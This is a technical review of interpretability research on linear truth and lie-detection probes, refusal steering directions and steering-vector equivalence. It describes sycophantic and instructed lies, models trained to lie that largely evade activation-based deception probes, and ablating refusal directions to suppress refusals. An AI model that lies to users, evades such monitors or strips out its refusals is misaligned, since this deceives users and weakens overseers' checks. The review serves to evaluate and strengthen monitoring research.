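Ying and colleagues propose that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones valid for all types of truth to ones valid for only one. They had a language model write about 1,200 true and false claims for each of four types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical and fictional). For ethical truth, they took 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing dataset. Most experiments used the middle layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where each probe's AUROC exceeded 0.95 on the type of truth it was trained on.

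The word "not" probably doesn't fully explain the good transfer among the five types. The language model made some of the false claims by adding "not" to true ones, but it made others by changing a number or a name. If "not" marked a third of the false claims, a detector for that word would have an AUROC of about 0.67, far below the 0.99 that Ying and colleagues measured for transfer from definitional to empirical claims.

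The model answered science questions first on their own, then with a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. The sycophantic lies were the cases in which it switched to the expert's answer. Each lie had a control with the same question and biography in which the expert favoured the model's original answer, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the biography or the subject.

In a third set, true and false statements followed the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Ying and colleagues labelled the true statements as lies because they violate what the user asked for. A probe for literal truth should therefore rank this set in reverse, with an AUROC near 0, and a probe for honesty toward the user should have an AUROC near 1. Probes trained on the five types of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55, as they did on sycophantic lies, so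 they tracked neither literal truth nor honesty toward the user, even though the sentences were ordinary factual claims. A probe trained on this set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types, which means its ranking was partly reversed.

To do well on every domain, the probe trained on all of them together has to score "Paris is in France" as truthful in an ordinary conversation and as a lie after the instruction to be dishonest. A direction for literal truth can't do this, because the sentence is true in both cases. The joint probe may represent honesty toward the user, or it may add up separate detectors, as in the model with $K$ kinds of statement. Ying and colleagues tested it only on domains covered by its training data, so the result doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. It shows that one vector can classify statements from all the domains, but not that the domains share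 a common variable for truth.

Another study seems to contradict the result on sycophancy, but it defines the label differently. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, reports that probes trained on sycophancy detect false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey compared prompts in which the user states a wrong opinion with prompts in which the user states a right one, and read the activation before the model answered. Because those prompts differ in whether the user's claim is true, transfer to other false statements is much less surprising than transfer from lies the model tells to please someone. Two directions called "sycophancy" can fail to match simply because one concerns the user's statement and the other the model's reply.

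Ying and colleagues also compared the chat models with their base models. Probes trained on four of the truth types (all but the ethical one) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, against 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. They suggest that training a model to be an assistant makes its representation of sycophancy less like those of other kinds of untruth, which might help explain why assistants are more sycophantic. In the Qwen models, the geometric part of this pattern appeared only with a much stronger penalty on the probe weights, so it's too early to rely much on it.

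### The Mahalanobis cosine

Ying and colleagues found that the plain cosine between two probes is a poor guide to transfer. For most pairs of domains it was close to zero, including pairs that transferred at 0.99. They replaced it with the Mahalanobis cosine,

$$\cos_{\Sigma_x}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma_x\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma_x\, w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma_x\, w_B}} ,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the test activations, true and false together. The scores of the two probes are $w_A \cdot x$ and $w_B \cdot x$. Their covariance is

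$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_A \cdot x,\; w_B \cdot x) = w_A^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(x)\, w_B = w_A^\top \Sigma_x\, w_B ,$$

and setting $w_B = w_A$ gives the variance of one probe's scores. The fraction is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. The Mahalanobis cosine of two probes is therefore exactly the correlation of their scores on the test data.

The two cosines can have opposite signs. For example, if $w_A = (1, 10)$, $w_B = (1, -10)$, and the coordinates are uncorrelated with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, the plain cosine is −0.98 and the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.98. The probes give opposite weights to the second coordinate, but it hardly varies, so they score each text nearly the same. Real activations also have many dimensions in which probes can differ with little effect on their scores. In these data, most of the variation lay in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions.

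Across pairs of domains, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in the transferred probe's AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the comparison to three models, several layers and 24 datasets, some of them about gender or the topic of a text. $R^2$ was above 0.93 in every condition with the Mahalanobis cosine and ranged from 0.06 to 0.72 with the plain cosine.

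They also proved why the line is so straight. One of the two probes is always a reference probe, trained on labelled data from the domain where the other is tested. Suppose the reference is the Fisher discriminant, and let $z$ be its own signal-to-noise ratio there. A probe with signal-to-noise ratio $s$ then has a within-class correlation of $r = s/z$ with the reference. Putting this into the formula for $\rho$ gives

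$$\cos_{\Sigma_x} = \frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1 + z^2/4}{1 + s^2/4}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{s}{\sqrt{4 + s^2}} \quad \text{as } z \to \infty .$$

For Gaussian scores, the AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both quantities rise steeply with $s$ at first and then level off at nearly the same rate, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

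The limit $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$ is the correlation between the probe's scores and the true-or-false labels. When $z$ is very large, the reference scores hardly vary within a class, so they are nearly a copy of the labels. In the experiments with truth in Llama-3.3-70B, $z$ averaged 285. Much of that is probably overfitting, since an AUROC of 0.95 on new data corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of only 2.3. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte computed $z$ and the cosine on the half of the data used to train the reference, and the AUROC on the other half. In effect, they used how well a probe's scores match the labels on one half of a dataset to predict how well they match on the other half.

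We should expect an $R^2$ of 0.98 from that, and it comes closer to restating the transfer results than to giving an independent geometric explanation of them. Computing the reference requires labels from the new domain, and anyone who has them can measure the AUROC directly.

With $z = 285$, the formulas give these values:

| Signal-to-noise ratio $s$ | AUROC | Mahalanobis cosine with the reference | Correlation of scores within a class |
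|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.89 | 0.014 |

Two probes can therefore have a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.89 and almost no agreement about which true statements score as most true. The last column shows the result of replacing $\Sigma_x$ with the within-class covariance $\Sigma$. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte made this replacement, $R^2$ fell to 0.83, and they list it as a mistake to avoid. It is a mistake when the goal is to predict AUROC, but the within-class version is the more demanding test of whether two probes represent the same thing. That test should use data that trained neither probe.

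The straight line also depends on a reference that nearly reproduces the labels. When the reference was a difference of means, $R^2$ was 0.79. The cosine was still the correlation between two sets of scores, but the reference's scores were no longer a close substitute for the labels.

The Mahalanobis cosine is still a reasonable measure of how similarly two probes score a set of texts. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, the plain cosine had a correlation of only 0.59 with how well probes transferred, so "orthogonal" probes in that study may still have agreed on many texts. But the Mahalanobis cosine depends on which texts are used. The same two probes can have a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.9 on encyclopaedia facts and 0.1 on sycophantic answers.

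### Erasing truth directions

Two probes that agree on everything tested might still use different information. Erasure tests this by removing one direction and checking whether the concept is still readable. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP, 2020) trains a probe, removes its weight vector's direction from the activations, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats. Each new direction is perpendicular to all earlier ones.

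Ying and colleagues ran INLP on all domains together. The accuracy of the first direction ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a scenario about insider trading. The next four directions also did well across domains, even though all five have cosines of exactly 0 with one another. Finding a direction that works in every domain is therefore no evidence that it is the only one.

This result does not imply five truth variables, because INLP counts readouts and one variable can have several. In the earlier example with two coordinates and a single concept, ablating the discriminant left an AUROC of 0.75, so INLP would return two perpendicular directions for that concept.

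After removing the shared directions, Ying and colleagues also removed those that only some domains shared, then trained a probe on each domain separately. Most of the resulting directions still classified their own domain well but were near chance on all the others. These might be truth directions for a single domain, or they might reflect patterns in how the language model wrote the claims, such as the kind of detail it changes to make a fictional claim false. No test statement from within a single domain can distinguish these two explanations.

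LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes a concept more thoroughly. For two classes with mean difference $\Delta\mu$ and average activation $\bar{x}$, it comes to

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot (x - \bar{x})}{w \cdot \Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu , \qquad w = \Sigma_x^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

The method measures the concept with the discriminant and subtracts it along the difference between the class means. This removes the whole difference, so the two classes end up with the same mean. After that, no linear classifier trained in the usual way can do better on those data than always giving the same answer.

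When Ying and colleagues erased one type of truth with LEACE, probes for that type fell to chance, but new probes for the other types still classified their own type almost perfectly. If all five types had depended on one shared displacement, erasing it for one type would have erased it for all. So probes can transfer almost perfectly between two types, as they do between definitional and empirical claims, even if each type also has information of its own. The retrained probes transferred well to some types and not at all to others, depending on which type had been erased. This pattern is the best evidence in the paper for directions of intermediate generality.

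They then estimated how much of the representation each group of domains shares by fitting a model to all the transfer and erasure results. The fit assigned most of the representation to groups of three to six domains. It penalized the size of each part equally, whether one domain used it or six, even though a part used by six domains accounts for many more of the measured AUROCs. This biases the method toward shared parts, so the small share it assigned to single domains is hard to interpret.

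### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues then added INLP directions to the activations of Llama-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Fourteen domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, multiplying the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93.

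The effects were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the right answer, and negligible where it favoured the wrong one. The helpful directions worked mostly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but it increased the likelihood of the wrong one more.

Ying and colleagues suggest that general truth directions may be useful for monitoring but play no causal part in the model's answers. Their experiment gives little support for this. All the directions were probe weights, which tend to steer weakly even when the model uses the concept. The test questions were also factual, as was most of the domain-specific training data, while the general direction had to cover sycophancy too. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one, which suggests that the match between training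 data and questions mattered more than generality.

### Models trained to lie

Most of the lies in this research come from prompts that ask for them or reward them. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) also tested detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe, after checking those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. On prompted lies, two activation probes and two other detectors improved with model capability across 31 models. On the models trained to lie, both probes did much worse. The only detector that still performed well was a language model that read the written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

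Two deception probes could therefore agree on every prompted lie because both respond to something about the prompt, such as an invitation to play a role. Testing the probes on models trained to lie without such an invitation could reveal this.

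## Equal effects under steering: the case of refusal

If adding either of two vectors makes a model refuse requests equally often, it is tempting to conclude that both vectors represent refusal. That conclusion needs four premises:

- Each vector changed the model's behaviour.
- The change depended on the vector's direction, so most other vectors of the same length would not have caused it.
- The two changes were equal on a measure fine enough to show the differences that matter.
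- Only one variable inside the model can cause this change.

In studies of refusal, steering usually makes models refuse more often. Equal effects don't show that two directions represent the same concept, mostly because the usual measure doesn't capture why a model refuses, and several variables can lead to the same decision. For example, judging a request harmful and deciding to refuse it may be separate variables.

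A short calculation shows how much depends on the measure. Let $B$ be a score for some behaviour, such as the log-odds that the model refuses a particular request. For a small step along $v$,

$$\Delta B \approx \alpha\, g \cdot v ,$$

where $g$ lists how fast $B$ changes with each coordinate of the activation. Two vectors have equal effects on $B$ whenever $g \cdot (v_1 - v_2) = 0$. That is a single equation. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates, so the difference between two vectors with equal effects can lie anywhere in a space of 4,095 dimensions. Every further behaviour or request has its own $g$ and adds an equation. A test that averages everything into one refusal rate therefore says very little about whether two vectors are alike, and a test that keeps many behaviours apart says much more.

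### Eleven directions and one refusal rate

Joad and colleagues extracted eleven directions from different kinds of refusal, and these look like a clear case of different vectors with the same effect. Each direction came from 32 requests that call for one kind of non-compliance and 32 harmless requests. Directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences, because directions for the same category from separate samples had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99.

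But those cosines are weaker evidence of a shared refusal component than they seem. For ten of the eleven directions, the harmless requests came from the same pool, so anything unusual about that pool affects all ten. Suppose the average activations for two refusal categories and for the harmless pool are all equally far apart. The three averages then form an equilateral triangle, and the two mean differences meet at the harmless average at 60 degrees. Their cosine is 0.5, even though the two categories are no more similar to each other than either is to harmless requests.

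At the strengths in the main comparison, most of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. Two directions that both push the refusal rate to its ceiling look equal however different they are. The results for weaker steering in Gemma-2-9B allow a better comparison. Six of the directions, each at a suitable strength, made the model refuse about two thirds of the harmless requests, and its refusal rates on harmful requests under these six differed by no more than five percentage points. That supports the claim of a common trade-off. However, these rates were also close to the ceiling, and with 100 harmful requests a real difference of five points could easily go unnoticed.

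There is at least one exception. Steering Qwen-7B along the direction for incomplete requests left both refusal rates at about the level reported for the unsteered model.

That unsteered level is doubtful. Joad and colleagues sorted requests by whether the model had refused them and put equal numbers of each kind in the test, so the unsteered model should refuse half of the harmless requests. But Gemma refused only about a quarter of them under the weakest steering, and Llama also refused about a quarter without any steering. Steering toward refusal shouldn't halve the number of refusals, so it's more likely that the models answered many of these requests differently in the test than during the sorting, perhaps because the settings differed. If so, part of the apparent rise in refusals of harmful requests was there before any steering.

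Perhaps all eleven directions cause refusal through one shared component. The obvious candidate is the direction for general safety refusals. Four of the others come from requests that are incomplete, treat the model as human, exceed its abilities or have no definite answer. Their cosines with the safety direction are 0.13, 0.23, 0.30 and 0.31, respectively. At a medium steering strength, the higher the cosine among these four, the more harmless requests Gemma refused, and every direction with a cosine above 0.5 made it refuse nearly all of them.

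Overlap with the safety direction explains the order of the effects but not their sizes. If only the part along the safety direction counted, a push of 100 along the direction for incomplete requests would have the same effect as a push of 13 along the safety direction. Gemma still answered most harmless requests after a push of 10 along the safety direction, but it refused most of them after the push of 100 along the other direction. So something else in that vector also leads to refusals. It could be a second route to the same decision, or general disturbance from a very large push. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help distinguish these explanations, but the random controls in the main results concern SAE latents.

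### The reasons a model gives

The directions look much less alike when we compare the reasons for refusal in the models' answers. Joad and colleagues steered the models with each direction on 25 harmful requests that the models already refused without steering, and had a language model classify the reason in each answer. The table shows the most common class of reason for five of the directions and its share of the answers.

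| Direction extracted from | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as human | Inability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| Questions with no definite answer | Inability, 92% | Safety, 48% | Inability, 80% |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
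| General safety refusals | Safety, 100% | Safety, 80% | Safety, 100% |

Steering Gemma along the direction for requests beyond its abilities made it respond to harmful requests by explaining that an AI can't act in the physical world. These responses are good evidence that the directions differ. Responses that cite safety are weaker evidence, because we would expect Gemma to give them for harmful requests without any steering.

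The classifier that counted refusals hides these differences. It agreed with human annotators on 96% of the answers on which the annotators agreed with one another. The annotators disagreed about others, including requests for clarification and statements of inability followed by partial help, and the classifier counted these as refusals. Steering along the non-safety directions tends to produce such answers. The eleven directions may therefore appear equal partly because the classifier counts both "I can't help with that" and "What do you mean?" as refusals.

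The directions might reflect the topics of the prompts rather than the reasons for refusing. To test this, Joad and colleagues rewrote the prompts behind a direction, keeping their topics but inviting a different kind of refusal. They then extracted a new direction and steered Gemma with it. They count four of six rewritings as successes, but only one is convincing, with answers citing inability rising from 6 to 26 out of 50. In the other three, answers citing safety rose from 26 to between 30 and 33, and differences of that size are common by chance with 50 answers. They also compared the results with the model before steering, when steering with the original direction would have been a better baseline because it shows what the rewriting changed.

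Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something the model can't know, one asks for something it shouldn't provide, and each of these has its own answerable counterpart. The two refusal directions therefore don't share a pool of harmless examples, which could inflate their cosine similarity. In six models, the similarity peaked across layers at between 0.70 and 0.79.

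Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the answerable prompts, though the size of the effect varied a lot between models. The models again gave different reasons for refusing. In Son and colleagues' example, the part specific to knowledge refusals led the model to cite missing information, and the part specific to safety refusals led it to cite safety. They propose that a model first commits to refusing and specifies the grounds only in its last layers. If so, the refusal rate measures the commitment, and two vectors can have the same effect on it but lead to different grounds for refusing.

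Each direction has a cosine of 0.92 to 0.95 with the direction halfway between the two, which the paper cites as support for a common component. This is not additional evidence, because it follows from the cosine between the two directions. A cosine of 0.70, for example, gives $\sqrt{(1 + 0.70)/2} = 0.92$. The probe results are more informative. Probes trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58 to 63% on safety refusals. If the two probes detected the same thing, transfer should work about equally well both ways. A badly placed threshold could also cause the gap, and measuring AUROC would have ruled that out.

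### Refusals in other contexts

Two vectors can have equal effects in one context and hardly any effect in another. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals caused by an instruction to refuse everything in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They added directions to induce refusals and ablated them to suppress refusals. They counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, which prevents a direction from scoring well by breaking the model.

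Three extraction methods gave directions with similar effects on safety refusals in Qwen2.5-3B, and two of the three did so in Llama-3.1-8B. The same directions did little to suppress refusals that the models had been instructed to make. Researchers who tested only harmful requests would have concluded that these directions control refusal in general.

Wang and colleagues infer that several distinct directions can control safety refusals. But the two methods that worked in both models may have found nearly the same vector. One takes the difference of means, and the other takes the main axis of the paired differences without first subtracting their average. If all pairs share a large shift, that axis lies close to the difference of means. Wang and colleagues don't report the cosine between the two vectors, which would have shown whether they were distinct.

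### Ablation and shared latents

In Qwen, ablating some of Joad and colleagues' eleven directions had a large effect on refusals, while ablating others had almost none. In Gemma, ablating a single direction rarely made a difference.

Two directions can have equal effects under steering even if they represent different concepts. Suppose a model refuses requests that are dangerous and requests that lack necessary information. Adding either direction makes the model refuse, but after the danger direction is ablated, it can still refuse because information is missing. A separate question is whether ablating one direction also changes how strongly the other is present (representational independence).

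Joad and colleagues argue for a shared core of refusal because ablating a direction built from all eleven categories had a broad effect. However, the figures for this mixed direction in their summary don't match the mixed directions in their detailed results, which had weaker effects in all three models. The figures match directions built in other ways, including one from a single dataset of safety refusals. In Gemma, two directions from the same dataset of safety refusals also had completely different effects under ablation, which suggests that ablation results depend heavily on details of the extraction.

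Their other evidence for a shared core comes from SAE latents. For each category they ranked 16,384 latents by the difference in how often each was active on refused and on answered requests, and kept the top 1,000. Between 878 and 893 latents, depending on the layer, were on all eleven lists.

Ties may account for much of this overlap. Most latents are probably never active in either group, so their difference is exactly zero. If fewer than 1,000 latents have a positive difference, latents tied at zero fill the rest of the list, and a sorting program will usually pick the same ones each time. Counting the latents with positive differences would show whether ties explain the overlap.

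The shorter lists of ten latents used for steering should avoid this problem. Steering with the resulting SAE directions made Gemma refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, much as steering with the mean differences did. Random sets of latents had much weaker effects. Some latents were specific to one category, such as requests to transcribe audio or to predict the future exactly.

The labels of the shared latents are less stable. A language model labelled one latent as a detector of harmful public communications when shown examples from all the datasets, and as a detector of requests for unsupported media when shown only requests beyond the model's abilities. A latent that is active in every category may therefore represent something more general than refusal.

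### Over 800 perpendicular vectors for writing code

In 2024 a researcher posted a more extreme case on an AI safety forum, using Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 coordinates. Adding a certain vector of length 7 at layer 8 made the model answer in Python code. The researcher then used gradient descent to search for other vectors that led to nearly the same activations at layer 16, requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code.

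If equal effects implied the same concept, this small model would have over 800 perpendicular directions for code. A more modest explanation came up in the comments: there is one true code direction, and each of the vectors has a small component along it. A simple bound limits how large these components can be. Let $c$ be the code direction and $u_1, \dots, u_n$ the perpendicular vectors, all scaled to length 1. The squared components of $c$ along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than its squared length, so

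$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c \cdot u_i)^2 \leq 1 .$$

If every cosine is 0.3, then $0.09\,n \leq 1$, so there can be at most 11 vectors. For 800 vectors, the root-mean-square cosine is at most $1/\sqrt{800} = 0.035$.

If the vectors are only nearly perpendicular, with cosines of up to 0.01 between them, at most 12 can have a cosine of 0.3, so allowing small deviations from a right angle barely raises the limit. A commenter calculated a limit of 23, but the derivation counts each pair of vectors once instead of twice when expanding the squared length of a sum.

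The lengths of the vectors make the shared-component explanation seem even less plausible. The new vectors had a length of about 20, almost three times that of the original, and they stopped working when scaled down to 7. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.7 along $c$. If that component caused the effect, a vector along $c$ with a length of 0.7, a tenth of the original's, would be enough to make the model write code.

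Random vectors should then work fairly often too. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and $c$ has a standard deviation of 0.022. About one random vector in 18 would have a cosine of at least 0.035 with $c$, and steering with it at length 20 should also produce code. Nobody in the thread reports trying this. The test would take little compute, and it would be surprising if it succeeded.

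The averages of these vectors give some evidence for a shared component. The average of the first 20 did not produce code, but it was also much shorter than the individual vectors. Averaging $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length divides the length by $\sqrt{n}$, so this average had a length of about $20/\sqrt{20} = 4.5$, and the individual vectors already failed at length 7. When the researcher multiplied the averages by $\sqrt{n}$, they did produce code, which is hard to explain if the vectors have nothing in common. They probably share something, but too little to explain why each works by itself.

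The search may also have exploited how later layers respond to unusually large changes in the activations. Each vector had 2,048 adjustable numbers, and the search only had to reproduce one set of activations on an example prompt. Another commenter suggested that each vector promotes a different word that is common in code, after which the model continues in code. Under either explanation, the vectors have the same effect because an optimiser selected them for it, and there is no sign that the model uses 800 directions for code without steering. Measuring how strongly each vector is present in activations while the model writes ordinary code would help to test whether it does.

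### The claim that steering vectors are non-identifiable

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents. To a first approximation, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes the model's logits (its scores for each possible next token) by $\alpha J(x)\,v$. The matrix $J(x)$, called the Jacobian, holds how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation on prompt $x$. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J(x)\,v_0 = 0$, the model ignores it, and

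$$J(x)(v + v_0) = J(x)\,v .$$

So $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect on the output, and so do $v$ and $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$.

The algebra is correct, but the Jacobian depends on the prompt. Two vectors are equivalent in general only if their difference is a direction that has no effect on the model's output for any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise this and argue that prompts share these directions because the model's weights determine them, but this is an assumption. The Jacobian has tens of thousands of rows and only a few thousand columns, so its shape does not guarantee that any such direction exists.

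The paper estimates that the model ignores 86 to 94% of its activation space by counting the directions in which activations from 200 prompts varied noticeably, rather than by computing a Jacobian. A set of 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions this method would label at least 95% of the space as ignored whatever the network did with it. It also measures the wrong thing, since activations may never vary along some direction in ordinary text, yet pushing them that way may change the output a great deal. The paper concedes that it didn't check whether the directions with little variation are the ones the model ignores.

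The printed fractions also don't follow from the printed formula, $(d - \text{rank})/d$. For Llama, with $d = 4096$ and a rank of 57, the formula gives 0.986, but the table has 0.943. For Qwen, with $d = 2048$ and a rank of 139, it gives 0.932, but the table has 0.861. The printed values equal $1 - \text{rank}/1000$ in every row.

The paper's own logit measurements test the claim directly. After steering with $v$, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector of the same length and measured how far the logits moved. If the model ignored most perpendicular directions, the logits should have moved little. In Qwen, the added vector moved them 85 to 105% as far as steering had, and in Llama 54 to 84% as far.

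The paper draws the opposite conclusion by comparing these distances with the distance between the logits under $v$ and under a random vector of the same length. The ratio of the first distance to the second was below 1 for every trait. But adding a perpendicular vector of length $L$ moves the activation by $L$, whereas replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length moves it by about $\sqrt{2}\,L$. If the model were equally sensitive to every direction, the ratio would therefore be about $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$. The values for Qwen are between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's are lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, so the perpendicular vectors affected its logits somewhat less than equal sensitivity would predict.

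The main experiment compared texts generated by steering with $v$ to texts generated by steering with $v$ plus a random perpendicular vector, for five traits such as formality and sentiment. Classifiers scored the texts, and the standardised difference averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. With 100 texts in each group, two identical vectors would give an average absolute difference of about 0.11 by chance, so the experiment found essentially no difference.

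That result could have two uninteresting explanations. First, the perturbation may have been too small. The perpendicular vector had length 1, while $v$ kept its original length, which the paper doesn't report. If $v$ had length 10, adding the perpendicular vector would turn it by less than 6 degrees. Second, steering with $v$ may have hardly affected the scores. The tables omit scores for unsteered text. A plot of scores against steering strength starts at zero strength, but the paper gives no effect size for steering compared with no steering.

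This matters most for the two sentiment vectors in Llama with a cosine of −0.54. If steering worked and its effect were roughly linear, they should usually have moved sentiment in opposite directions. Two vectors that did nothing would have produced the same scores.

Some of the results also contradict the claim of equivalence. In a test with 50 perpendicular vectors per trait, three of the ten average differences were between 0.24 and 0.29, above the limit of 0.2 for a negligible difference. In a test on different kinds of prompts, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7. The paper's explanation is that the classifier scores for these traits have higher variance, but standardised differences are divided by the standard deviation, so higher variance should have made them smaller.

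They are still right that behaviour doesn't determine the vector, but for a simpler reason. A single behavioural score gives one equation for thousands of unknowns, so very different vectors can have the same effect on it even if every direction affects the model's output. Measuring more behaviours narrows the set of vectors that fit, so better testing can reduce the problem, contrary to the paper's claim that no amount of behavioural data can resolve it.

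### Designing a fair test

To show that two steering vectors have the same effect, researchers must fix the comparison before they see the results. The closest existing design tests one vector at a time. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models along mean differences for seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of questions, then kept them fixed for a final test on new questions. Raj accepted a strength only if accuracy on three general benchmarks fell by no more than a preset limit, even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval.

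With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still had their intended effect and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. Settings that look good on the data used to choose them often fail on other data, so a comparison of two vectors also needs new questions.

Two vectors should be compared at strengths that give them the same small side effect on unrelated text, as in Sadeghi and Becker's search for the best steering direction. Both strengths should also be well below the point where the behaviour saturates.

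Steering with random vectors shows how much effect an arbitrary vector would have, but one random vector is too few. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, a 2026 study of how models plan stories, found that a single random direction moved the target measure by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 points at another, and neither change was plausibly due to chance. Raj's design also includes vectors extracted using shuffled labels, which are a stricter control.

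A steering vector can outperform good random controls even if its effect is not specific to that vector. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports tests of a vector meant to make a model perform a particular task. In Qwen, the vector had a normalised effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random vector of the same length, but three structured comparison vectors of that length had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. In Llama, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.82, and no comparison vector exceeded 0.09. The same test would therefore find several vectors with similar effects in Qwen but only one effective vector in Llama.

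A fair test also needs positive controls. Steering with each vector must have a clear effect compared with no steering, or there is nothing to compare. The test must also detect a difference between two directions known to differ, such as refusal and politeness, and show equivalence between two vectors extracted for the same concept from separate halves of the data. If it fails either check, its result on a new pair is weak evidence.

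The behaviours tested should include those for which competing interpretations predict different effects. For refusal, these are the reasons the model gives, refusals that follow from instructions, and answers to questions whose answers the model can't know. Raj measured how steering toward one behaviour changed the others, so each vector has seven measured effects instead of one. Cosines between the directions predicted these cross-effects only modestly.

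The answer format should vary too. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of matched length. The average standardised effect was 4.9 with the original answer coding and zero when the coding was reversed. Two vectors could have identical effects in the original format just because both push the model toward the same answer symbol.

Finally, researchers have to decide how large a difference they will tolerate. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two effects are equal, because a small study can miss a real difference. In an equivalence test, researchers instead conclude that two effects are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely inside a margin fixed beforehand. With a standardised margin of 0.2, the threshold that Venkatesh and Kurapath use, researchers would need about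 430 independent texts per vector to have an 80% chance of finding two identical vectors equivalent.

Suppose two refusal directions, at strengths with equal side effects, make a model refuse 40% and 37% of harmless requests, and the equivalence margin, set beforehand, is five points. With 100 separate requests for each direction, the interval for the difference runs from −8 to 14 points, so the test is inconclusive. With 4,000 requests for each, it runs from 1.2 to 4.8 points. The difference is now statistically significant, but the two refusal rates count as equivalent because the whole interval lies within the margin.

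The reasons for refusing would need their own margin. When Gemma was steered with the direction for requests beyond its abilities, every answer cited inability, and when it was steered with the general safety direction, every answer cited safety. Even with only 25 answers per direction, this difference would exceed any reasonable margin.

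## Causal interchangeability inside the network

An interchange intervention copies one input's value along a direction into the model's run on another input, so real inputs determine the size of the change. In steering, researchers choose how much of a vector to add, so the result doesn't depend on how far the model's own activations vary along it. Two directions are causally interchangeable if copying along either one has the same consequences for every pair of inputs. This is the most demanding criterion for calling two directions the same, short of requiring identical vectors. Most published experiments test one direction at a time, so comparing two takes an extra step.

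### Readings and effects

Let $x$ be the activation on the input the model is processing (the base), and $x_s$ the activation on the input that supplies the new value (the source). The earlier interchange formula uses one unit vector $d$ as both the readout and the displacement. A more general version uses a readout $w$ and a separate displacement $v$:

$$x' = x + \frac{w \cdot (x_s - x)}{w \cdot v}\, v .$$

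Dividing by $w \cdot v$ gives the new activation the source's score, $w \cdot x' = w \cdot x_s$. LEACE, the erasure method used on truth directions, has the same form, with the average activation as the source.

The choice of version matters most for probes. In the earlier example, the concept moves activations by $(1, 0)$ and the best readout is proportional to $(0.25, -0.9)$. If base and source differ by exactly $(1, 0)$, an interchange along the readout alone moves the first coordinate by only 0.07. An interchange that uses the same readout but moves activations along $(1, 0)$ changes the first coordinate by the full 1. A probe's weights can therefore nearly fail an interchange test even though no other linear score reads the concept better.

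A linear approximation shows what the test requires of two directions. Let $z$ be any measure of the model's output, $g$ its gradient with respect to the activation, and $\Delta = x_s - x$. If we scale $v$ so that $w \cdot v = 1$, the interchange changes the output by

$$\Delta z \approx (w \cdot \Delta)\,(g \cdot v) .$$

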